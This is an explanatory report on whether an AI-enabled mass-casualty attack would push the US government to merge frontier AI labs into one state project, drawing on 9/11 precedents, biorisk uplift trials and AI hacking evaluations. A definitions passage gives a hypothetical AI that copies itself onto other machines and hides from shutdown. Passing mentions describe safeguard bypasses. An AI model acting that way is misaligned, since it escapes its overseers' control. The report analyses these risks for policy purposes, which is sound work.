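# Would a Catastrophic Misuse of AI Lead Governments to Merge AI Development into One State Project?

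## The argument in five steps, and the terms it uses

AI governance is the study of how states and companies should control artificial intelligence. Some writers in the field expect that if an attack carried out with the help of AI killed enough people, governments, above all the US government, would end private control of the most powerful systems by taking over the leading AI companies or merging them into one state-run project. As of early December 2026, no such attack has happened and no government has taken over a leading AI company, so the claim is a forecast. People who debate it reason from older cases, such as the atomic bomb and the months after 11 September 2001, from what American law allows, and from past disputes between officials and AI companies.

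It sounds like one prediction, but it contains five:

1. People use AI in an attack that kills many others, and the public and the government blame AI for it.
2. The government responds by greatly extending its control over AI.
3. That control takes the form of one merged project, and not of rules for many companies.
4. The merged project becomes the dominant AI power.
5. From then on the main danger is no longer that people will misuse AI. It is that AI systems will act against everyone's intentions, or that the few people who run the project will gain too much power.

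Each step depends on the ones before it, so the argument as a whole is much weaker than any single step. Suppose someone gives each of the last four steps a 70% chance once the previous step has happened. The chance of getting from the attack to the last step is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The figures are invented, but they show how a person can find every step fairly convincing and still have to doubt the conclusion.

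### Who builds frontier AI, and what could go wrong

Private companies called frontier labs train the most capable AI models. The American ones that come up most in this debate are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Officials depend on these labs for knowledge as well as products. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the labs understand what they are building better than regulators do, so a sudden jump in the models' abilities might catch a government unprepared.

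Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu are not far behind their American competitors. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months in the spring of 2026, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 14. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that Beijing has little need to own these companies because it can already steer them through registration rules, state purchasing and its say over who gets computing power.

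A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called its model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Some developers, including several Chinese ones, publish the weights. Models released this way are called open-weight, and their developers cannot recall them. A merger of the American labs would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

In this report, the world is unipolar if one actor controls the most capable AI and multipolar if several rivals do. This distinction matters most for the fourth step. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A merged American project could have a monopoly at home and still fall far short of that if a foreign competitor were a few months behind.

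The argument involves three dangers. One is misuse, which means that people deliberately use AI to harm others, as when a small group gets a model to help it grow and release a deadly virus. Misuse that kills many people is a misuse catastrophe, or mass-casualty attack; the two terms mean the same here.

Misalignment, by contrast, means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, so it can cause harm that nobody wanted. For example, a company might set a system to design faster chips, and the system might find that it makes better progress by copying itself onto other people's machines and hiding from anyone who tries to shut it down.

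Power concentration means that a small group gains control over a state, or over the world, that others can no longer check. For example, officials could run the only advanced AI in a country and give it the work of most soldiers, police and civil servants. If they then lost an election and decided to stay, few people would still be in a position to stop them by refusing to cooperate. In everyday speech that would also count as misuse, but the two terms are kept separate here because, in the argument, a state project is a remedy for attacks by outsiders and a possible cause of abuse by insiders.

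### What "nationalization" runs together

Strictly, nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. In the debate over AI, people use the term for nearly any strong government role, and The Cairo Review argues that this hides the details that matter, which are who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decisions. It helps to ask separately who owns the labs, who decides what they do, and how many projects there are.

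The answers can vary independently, or nearly so.

| Who owns | Who decides | How many | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investors | The companies | Several | American AI in the early 2020s |
| Private investors | The state, where it chooses to | Several | Anthropic in June 2026, when the government restricted two of its models |
| Private investors | The company | One | A single lab pulls so far ahead, or training grows so expensive, that the others give up |
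| Private investors | The state | One | The labs pool staff and computers in a joint company that works to government orders |
| The state, in part | The company | Several | Intel, the chipmaker, in which the US government holds a stake |
| The state | The state | Several | China's three big telephone operators, which compete for customers |
| The state | The state | One | A government project that absorbs all the labs |

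The third step of the argument concerns only the "How many" column. Consolidation means that developers merge or close so that fewer remain, whoever owns them. Its end point is a single project, in which one organization alone develops the most capable AI in a country or alliance. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), treat consolidation as separate from government involvement. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) They expect Washington to want a large role for national security reasons, and they point out that it could get one through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies.

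A single project could also leave room for many sellers. In one design that Hadshar and Davidson raise, the project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Many private companies would then adapt the results and compete to sell them. This would still be a single project because only one body could make the underlying models, but customers could choose among sellers.

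Plenty of the evidence offered for a merger supports only the second step. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) warned that a major terrorist attack with AI could bring unpredictable and heavy-handed regulation. Its examples were direct regulation of safety filters, compulsory data collection, export controls and limits on distributing models, all of which many companies could obey while remaining separate. The piece urged labs to take terrorism more seriously, and an alarming account of the backlash would have strengthened its case, but its examples did not include a merger.

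### From voluntary tests to ownership

In 2024, two AI governance researchers proposed the term "soft nationalization" for government control of labs' activities through rules, contracts and compulsion rather than ownership. They expected American officials to use one policy lever after another as their security worries grew, and to turn to full ownership only as a last resort. They sorted these levers into thirteen groups, ranging from reporting duties and inspections to board seats, security clearances for researchers and state allocation of computing power. A simplified scale with five levels is enough to place most proposals.

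Voluntary testing is the bottom rung, and it is official American policy in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which opens with a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Labs may choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release for classified testing. Skadden nevertheless told its clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the scheme could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Outsiders can't easily judge how voluntary it is in practice. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and The Cairo Review cites reports that some AI executives already think the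 government expects early access.

Governments can move down the ladder as well as up. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so in this respect the state had more formal power over the labs in 2023 than in the summer of 2026.

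On the next rung, release review, the government can delay or stop a model. Something close to this happened about ten days after Trump signed the June order. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the government worked with the company on what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic's ownership did not change. There was no standing review procedure, and The Cairo Review describes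 officials, cloud providers and the lab improvising one.

Compelled contracts go further than the power to block a release, because they let a government require a lab to work for it on the government's terms. Fried of the Hudson Institute recounts that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for all lawful military purposes. Under a compelled contract, such a refusal would have no legal force.

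A contractor consortium would draw the labs into a common programme. The labs would stay private, but officials would set the goals, researchers would need security clearances, and a joint committee of officials and executives might run the programme, much as the War Industries Board coordinated American manufacturers in the First World War. On this rung, the number of projects becomes an open question. There are still several projects if one lab takes cyber defence, another takes biology, and each goes on training its own models, but only one if they pool their computers for a joint training run. The third step depends on which of these happens, and two consortiums with the same contracts could differ on it.

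Ownership is the top rung of the ladder, though a small stake gives the government less control than heavy regulation does. Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading labs in early June 2026, and in July Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), mocked Republicans for handing the government shares in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. A letter from the Commerce Department let officials switch off Fable 5, which a ten per cent stake would not have done. A "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions comes closer to control, and a majority holding, like the one Washington took in General Motors in 2009, comes closer still.

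The soft-nationalization researchers' most drastic scenario is set in 2035. A biotech start-up builds an AI tool that makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. Though nobody has carried out an attack, the government buys the company, takes its staff into a national agency and bans everyone else from that line of research. The state takes full control of this one firm, while the big general-purpose labs remain separate companies under tighter rules.

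The term "soft nationalization" is fairly criticized as vague at its lower end. The government inspects drug companies and licenses their products, yet nobody says it has softly nationalized them. A workable standard is whether officials can make a lab do something it would otherwise refuse, or stop it from doing something it wants to do that is central to its business. Voluntary testing does not meet this standard, but the order on Fable 5 does, though only for two weeks.

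### What it takes for an attack to be a trigger

Writers who call the attack a trigger commit themselves to more than "first the attack, then the merger". A single project has to be more likely after an attack than it would have been without one, over the same years. In symbols:

P(single project | attack) > P(single project | no attack)

The effect of an attack is the difference between the two probabilities, so neither is enough on its own. Someone who puts the chance of a single American project by 2035 at 60% with or without an attack thinks the merger is likely and the attack irrelevant. Someone who puts it at 2% without an attack and 20% with one thinks the merger is unlikely either way, but that an attack would make it much more likely. Both could sincerely say that they expect "a mass-casualty attack, and perhaps a state project afterwards", even though they disagree about how likely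 the project is and whether an attack would affect it.

So the right-hand side needs its own estimate, which probably shouldn't be near zero. Hadshar and Davidson discuss three pressures towards a single project that don't depend on an attack, although they think none of them makes it inevitable. First, the cost of training may drive smaller labs out. But if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both break even, and antitrust law also discourages monopoly. Second, a lab whose AI speeds up its own research might pull away from the others, though regulators could limit its lead, for example by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The third pressure is national security, which was also the main reason Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that Washington would merge the labs.

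The Cairo Review names four developments that could move Washington towards direct control: a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, a major training run that officials hear of too late, military reliance on the labs' models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. An attack is not among these four, but the Review includes a catastrophic cyber or biological incident in its conditions for outright seizure, alongside a military crisis and the arrival of AI far beyond human ability.

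Some people are already calling for public ownership without a disaster to prompt them. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urged the American left in November to seize the AI companies, and a draft bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Such calls are weak evidence about what governments will do. Adam Thierer, who opposes state control of AI, observes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for central management or public ownership. The United States responded to most of those demands by regulating or by doing nothing. Still, the idea already has supporters on both left and right, so it would be harder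 to credit a future attack with creating that support.

Comparing futures that contain an attack with futures that do not can also mislead. AI good enough to help a small group kill thousands is probably also good enough to alarm generals and to tempt a government to take charge for other reasons. An attack and a merger would then tend to occur together even if neither caused the other. A fair test of whether an attack makes a merger more likely would compare futures in which the models are equally capable. An attack might even make a merger less likely, because a frightened Congress could ban the dangerous lines of research outright and leave a merged project with less to do.

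Even if a single state project would come anyway, an attack could change its date and form. A merger in 2029 would involve weaker models than one in 2033, and perhaps a different president. If officials put the merger together in the weeks after a massacre, it would rest on emergency powers and whatever agreements they could press the labs into signing. With a planned merger, Congress could spend a year or two on the law and include court oversight, inspectors and an end date. The Cairo Review describes the American danger as a long period of private autonomy followed by a rushed and legally improvised intervention. Someone who thinks a single project is inevitable could therefore reject the word "trigger" and still have good reason to care whether the attack comes first.

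## Which attacks could set off a takeover

The first step of the argument requires both an attack and a public that blames AI for it. The blame gets less attention, though it may be the harder condition to meet. After an epidemic, investigators might never learn whether the culprits had used a chatbot. Even if they learned that the culprits had, the chatbot might have been Chinese, which would be a weak reason for Washington to take over OpenAI.

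### What makes a disaster change policy

In AI governance, a "warning shot" is an event that alerts the world to a danger while there is still time to act. In 2026 a group of researchers who want governments to halt the race to superintelligence listed eight conditions for a useful warning shot. They judged several possible disasters against the first seven, leaving out the eighth because it depends more on politics than on the disaster. Two of their cases matter most for a government takeover.

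| Condition | What it requires | Engineered pandemic | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Yes; safeguards leak and open-weight models keep improving | Yes; hackers have already used AI agents against government networks |
| Timely | It comes while action can still help | Doubtful, if it overwhelms governments while AI progress goes on | Probably |
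| Visceral | People feel the harm | Yes | Yes, if a service they rely on stops |
| Sudden | The harm comes within a short time | Yes | Doubtful; attacks may just grow slowly more common |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Yes | Doubtful, after years of warnings |
| Attributed to AI | People think AI played a real part | Hard to establish | Fairly easy |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely; AI would also help to fight the disease | Unlikely; people would want AI for defence |
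| Response ready | A worked-out policy has well-placed supporters | No verdict | No verdict |

The researchers concluded that a warning shot strong enough to bring an adequate response may well never come. The response to COVID-19 supports this view. The disease caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little of the obvious preparation for another pandemic, such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring wastewater.

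But they were asking what would make governments restrain AI, whereas a state that takes over the labs usually wants what the labs make. So the missing backlash, which the researchers count as a failure, may not prevent a takeover and could even make one more likely. If officials believe both that AI made an attack possible and that only better AI will stop the next one, they have a motive to bring the best models under their own control rather than pause development.

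Surprise also matters less for a takeover than for a pause. A pause requires persuading many sceptics, including some in rival countries, and an event that everyone had predicted won't persuade them. A takeover needs the support of a president, a few senior officials and perhaps Congress, some of whom may have wanted more control for years and would need an opportunity more than persuasion.

The more control the government wants over AI development, the more sudden and visceral the harm would have to be. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 although nobody had died. But buying out several of the country's most valuable companies would take money and probably new legislation, and it's hard to imagine Congress providing either without a shock that voters had felt.

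For a pause, it may be enough that people blame AI in general. Before a government seizes American labs, people have to blame those labs, or officials have to decide that they can't do without them. Having a plan ready probably matters most, since frightened governments tend to use plans that already exist. Washington has already tried testing before release, export controls and compulsory reporting in some form, while a merger of the labs would take far more drafting.

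### The same attack in four versions

Suppose that in 2028 an engineered virus spreads from three American airports and kills 20,000 people. The versions of this scenario differ only in what investigators find out about who did it and with what help.

In the first version, a small group used a closed American model, meaning one that runs only on its developer's servers. The police find an account, and the company's records show months of questions about viruses. This is realistic because companies can monitor how people use closed models. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) described five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September, of scientists using Claude for research with possible weapons uses. In this version the government has a culprit its own courts can reach and a precedent for switching a model off. The public would want to know why a private company was selling such a model.

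Even so, the evidence would implicate only one lab. Its competitors would say that their own safeguards had held, and officials could withdraw the model, prosecute the company or license the whole industry without merging any labs. To support a single project, officials would also have to believe that no private company can be trusted with such a system, or that having five labs means having five places it can leak from. Distrust of private companies would spread fast if this one turned out to have hidden its records.

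In the second version, the attackers downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, removed its safeguards and ran it on their own computers. They would have had many models to choose from. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian count 368,944 text-generating models on the sharing site Hugging Face on a single day in May 2026, though most of these are probably weak or near-copies of one another. Seizing the American labs would not remove the downloaded copies, so Washington would have better reason to ban the hosting of Chinese models, punish the developer, tighten chip exports and make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. The American labs might gain, since they could argue that closed, monitored models are safer. The government might still turn to them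 because, if the dangerous models can't be withdrawn, the country needs much better AI for detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines. But that is a reason for large government contracts, which several companies could share.

In the third version, intelligence agencies trace the virus to a hostile state's military laboratory. The public would then mostly blame that state rather than the AI. Washington would want the AI labs to supply weapons, and it might compel contracts or pool the labs' computers for the war effort, so a merger could follow even if nobody blamed the labs. But a missile attack that killed as many people would create much the same pressure, so it's debatable whether AI misuse would be the trigger. This version is also unlikely. CSIS expects state sponsors of terrorism to prefer limited, deniable actions, partly because a group armed with advanced AI might develop abilities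 its sponsor didn't want it to have.

In the fourth version, nobody can settle what happened. Some virologists think the virus escaped from an ordinary laboratory, a suspect has wiped a computer, and two AI companies say their records are inconclusive. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and the FBI did not name a suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters until 2008. A commission might take two years to report, by which time the government would have spent its money on vaccines. But if the public believed AI was involved, a president who already wanted to take over the AI companies could act without proof, and the companies would struggle to refute the suspicion. In this version, the outcome depends mostly on what people in power wanted before the attack.

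So only the first version would implicate the American labs fairly directly, and it may be the least likely of the four for an attack on this scale. A careful attacker would avoid a model whose owner monitors its use, or would spread the questions over several accounts and several companies' models. The owner may also not have kept the conversations. Companies tend to keep conversations longer when their software has flagged them as dangerous, but software that failed to stop the misuse may have failed to flag it too. The virus itself may show no sign of having been designed with AI.

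The attackers whom police have connected to chatbots used cruder weapons, and attribution has been easiest for the attacks that killed the fewest people. Breaking Defense mentions the January 2025 bombing of a Cybertruck in Las Vegas, which police described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. CSIS reports that Indian investigators allege the main suspect in a bombing in Delhi that November had learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. In both cases the chatbot's reported role became public within months, and neither government responded by taking over an AI company.

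### How much AI helps with biological weapons

The best experiment on this subject had fairly reassuring results, but it tested models that are now well over a year old. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Without a teacher or a written protocol, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

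Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

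So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they warn against reading the result as a worst case.

How reassuring the trial still is depends on why the AI group did no better. Smarter chatbots won't change much if the novices lacked manual skill, but they might if the problem was bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and found that the models had often been wrong, for instance in recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route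 to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Together, the two studies suggest that by 2025 AI had mostly solved the problem of planning an experiment for beginners, but that carrying one out remained hard. The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the laboratory trial with late-2026 models, which nobody has yet published.

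### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have estimated the risk of a similar event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

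Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply a risk of about 1.5% a year. But in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that forecasters' median for a similar event fell from 0.3% to 0.2% a year after they saw the result of the laboratory trial. It rose to 0.7% if they imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The two surveys disagree because one concerns AI that knows a lot of virology and the other concerns whether this knowledge helps a beginner in the lab. Over ten years, a constant risk of 0.2% a year adds up to about 2%, and 1.5% a year to about 14%.

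A model of lone attackers in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives figures in the same range. The yearly chance that such an attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan its use. That increase means 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies that an epidemic of this kind kills well over a million people on average.

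These forecasts don't closely match the first step of the argument. The two surveys include laboratory accidents, all three forecasts count attacks in which AI played no part, and an epidemic anywhere in the world qualifies. But the threshold of 100,000 deaths seems far higher than what it would take to set off a takeover. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people. An attack that kills a few thousand must be more likely than one that kills 100,000, but nobody knows how much more likely.

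The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts what would bring the risk back down. They estimated it at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Officials could put both measures in place without merging any labs.

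### Why terrorists mostly use guns and bombs

An attack requires someone who wants to carry it out as well as the ability to do so. Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative organizations for which a failed experiment can be fatal. Testing a new weapon uses scarce money and gives the police more chances to notice. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, because they work. Most groups also have supporters, and a contagious disease would kill them too.

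The exceptions are people with no supporters to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists among its members and tried to make biological weapons, and the FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists", who want society to collapse. There are few such people, and many of them are incompetent, but AI may give them the skills they lack. The past behaviour of terrorists is therefore least useful for predicting what the attackers who matter most will do.

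Otherwise, CSIS expects AI to modestly raise the skill of low-level attackers, which could still kill many people. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people using instructions from a magazine, while the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168 with a device that took much more knowledge and organization. Breaking Defense suggests that AI could close gaps of this kind. The likeliest large attack to involve AI is probably a conventional one that kills one or two hundred people, with a chatbot used at some point in the planning. But it would be a weak trigger for a takeover. The Oklahoma City bombers learned from military training, manuals and a novel, and any lab under suspicion would point out that its model had only repeated information already available in libraries.

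### Whether a cyberattack would be enough

AI's hacking ability has advanced much faster than its usefulness in laboratory work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and sets models to break into them. In April 2026 a model completed one of these for the first time, a small and poorly defended network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models have now broken into its hardest network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded.

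The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so an attacker could afford to fail many times. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in separate tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

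AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, by the middle of 2027 anyone could download a model that hacks about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. But AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the big jumps of 2026.

A cyberattack could therefore come sooner than an engineered epidemic, and investigators could trace AI's part in it more easily, for instance by noticing that the attacker's code changed faster than a person can type. But past attacks have done far more economic damage than bodily harm. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline made a much bigger impression on Americans, because petrol stations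 ran dry. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom, the White House got involved, and the government issued mandatory security rules for pipelines. But it didn't nationalize the pipeline, and nobody seriously proposed nationalizing the makers of the software the hackers had used.

A cyberattack that costs a great deal but kills few people falls outside the usual meaning of a misuse catastrophe, and it would probably lead to release reviews and compulsory access for government defenders well before it led to a merger. However, intelligence agencies are much more interested in having their own model that can break into hardened networks than one that is good at virology, and a severe cyberattack would give them a public reason to ask for a model with hacking abilities.

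The two kinds of disaster could also overlap. If hackers kept the power off across several northern states for three weeks in January, people would die, possibly thousands of them, from the cold and in hospitals that had run out of fuel. Within days, investigators might be able to identify the model the hackers had used. If it was a closed American model, the labs would be in a worse position than after almost any epidemic.

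## What the United States took over after 11 September 2001

The argument's second step is that a government greatly extends its control after an attack. The closest modern test of this began on 11 September 2001, when nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners. Private airlines shared the blame, as AI labs might after a misuse catastrophe, because they were responsible for checking passengers and the hijackers had got through. Over the next three years or so, Congress passed five major laws in response.

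| Signed | Days after the attacks | Law | Main change | What stayed as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2001 | 11 | Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act | $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees for airlines | Airlines stayed private and went on competing |
| 26 October 2001 | 45 | USA PATRIOT Act | Wider powers to search, wiretap and demand records | Phone and internet companies stayed private |
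| 19 November 2001 | 69 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act | Federal staff replaced private airport screeners | Airlines and airports kept their owners |
| 25 November 2002 | 440 | Homeland Security Act | One department absorbed 22 agencies | The FBI and CIA stayed outside it |
| 17 December 2004 | 1,193 | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act | A new director oversaw all the intelligence agencies | The agencies stayed in their own departments |

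Congress moved fastest when it only had to spend money or give investigators more power. Reorganizing the government took one to three years. Only one of the five laws transferred work from private companies to the state.

### The airport screeners

Before the attacks, airlines hired contractors to screen passengers and mostly chose cheap ones. Pay was so low that annual turnover among screeners exceeded 100 percent at many large airports. On 11 October the Senate voted 100 to 0 for a bill to replace the contractors' screeners with federal staff (Voteview, *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 295*, 2001).

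The House was much less keen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, the bill it passed on 1 November also created a new security agency, but let contractors keep supplying the screeners under the supervision of uniformed federal agents. The House had rejected the Senate's version that day by 218 to 214. So seven weeks after the attacks, a majority of the House still opposed nationalizing a low-wage guard service that had plainly failed.

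The quarrel delayed the law for weeks, and President Bush had backed the House, according to Police Magazine's *Bush Signs Airport Security Bill*. An essay from the Hoover Institution argued for private screeners because the government could set higher standards and leave security firms to meet them. But the compromise Bush signed mostly followed the Senate's bill. The *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) made the head of the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) responsible for the day-to-day screening of passengers. The agency had a year to take over and hired some 50,000 people to do it. Five airports kept contractors under federal supervision as a trial, and from late 2004 others could apply to do the same. About twenty airports, including San Francisco's, still had private screeners in the 2020s.

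The government took over airport screening, the task that had gone wrong, but not the airlines, which were glad to give up the job. It did not have to buy out a valuable business, because the screening contractors' main asset was a workforce that the TSA could replace.

### Mergers inside the government

The Department of Homeland Security looks at first like the best precedent for merging the labs. According to EBSCO's *Homeland Security Department*, it combined 180,000 federal employees from 22 agencies, including the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Secret Service. Bush had first set up a much weaker White House office under Tom Ridge. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that critics in Congress soon complained that the agencies were resisting Ridge, who had no power over their budgets.

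A consortium of AI labs might turn into a single project in the same way. Officials would set up a joint committee, the labs would be slow to cooperate, and the committee's failure would become the argument for a merger. But all 22 agencies already belonged to the government, so Congress could move them by passing a law. It did not have to compensate shareholders, and rival companies were not bidding for the staff.

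The government did not merge even its own intelligence agencies into one organization. The commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004 that the agencies had failed to share what they knew, which was a strong argument for merging them. Congress instead put a Director of National Intelligence above them. The Pentagon kept the agencies that run spy satellites and intercept communications, along with most of the intelligence budget.

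### The companies that stayed private

Airlines were cheap to buy after the attacks of September 2001. Their shares lost around two fifths of their value on the first day of trading, and several companies were close to collapse. The government gave them cash and offered to guarantee their loans. In return for the guarantees it often took warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Its warrants in America West covered about a third of the company, but it never used any of its warrants to run an airline. It also let airlines fail. In December 2002 a federal board refused United Airlines a guarantee, and United filed for bankruptcy within days.

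Congress did not take over security in nuclear power, a more dangerous industry. Late in 2001 several senators proposed a federal force to guard the country's nuclear power stations, most of which were privately owned, but the bill did not pass. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead ordered the operators to tighten their own security.

The phone companies are probably a better guide to what would happen to AI labs, because the government wanted to use what they had. After the attacks the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' calls in bulk from several competing carriers. It did so at first on the president's authority alone, and from 2006 under secret court orders based on section 215 of the PATRIOT Act. One carrier, Qwest, refused to hand over records without a court order. In 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to companies that had cooperated with the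 agency's surveillance. Most Americans learned the extent of the collection only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked one of the court orders. Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015. The carriers remained separate and profitable private companies throughout.

That is a large extension of state control, comparable to compelled contracts on the scale from voluntary tests to ownership. It fits the second step of the argument well but does not support the third.

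### The anthrax letters

The hijackers used box cutters and ordinary planes. The anthrax letters, first mailed a week later, are closer to the misuse of a powerful technology, because the sender needed specialist skills and a dangerous research strain. The letters went to news organizations and to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. They killed five people and sickened 17, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*.

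Finding the culprit in the anthrax attacks took years. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation, Harvard Poll Questions Public's Preparedness for Anthrax Attack* (2010) quotes the official explanation that investigators had to wait for new scientific methods and had traced the spores to a single batch by 2007. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army research institute in Maryland, had made and looked after that batch. The FBI says it was about to bring charges when Ivins took his own life in the summer of 2008. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and concluded that Ivins had acted alone.

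No court ever tested this conclusion, and there are reasons to doubt it. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) has a section on ruling him out, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Other people had access to Ivins's flask, and the case against Ivins in particular relied on circumstantial evidence such as his late nights in the laboratory. In February 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The department published a reply the same day, which is in its collection of *Amerithrax Documents*.

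In October 2001 the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to override Bayer's patent on Cipro, an antibiotic that treats anthrax, and Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents. The government left the country's only maker of anthrax vaccine, BioPort, in private hands. BioPort had bought its plant from the state of Michigan three years earlier. New laws made laboratories register their stocks of the most dangerous germs and required background checks for the staff who handled them. Federal spending on defence against biological attack rose from well under a billion dollars a year to several billion.

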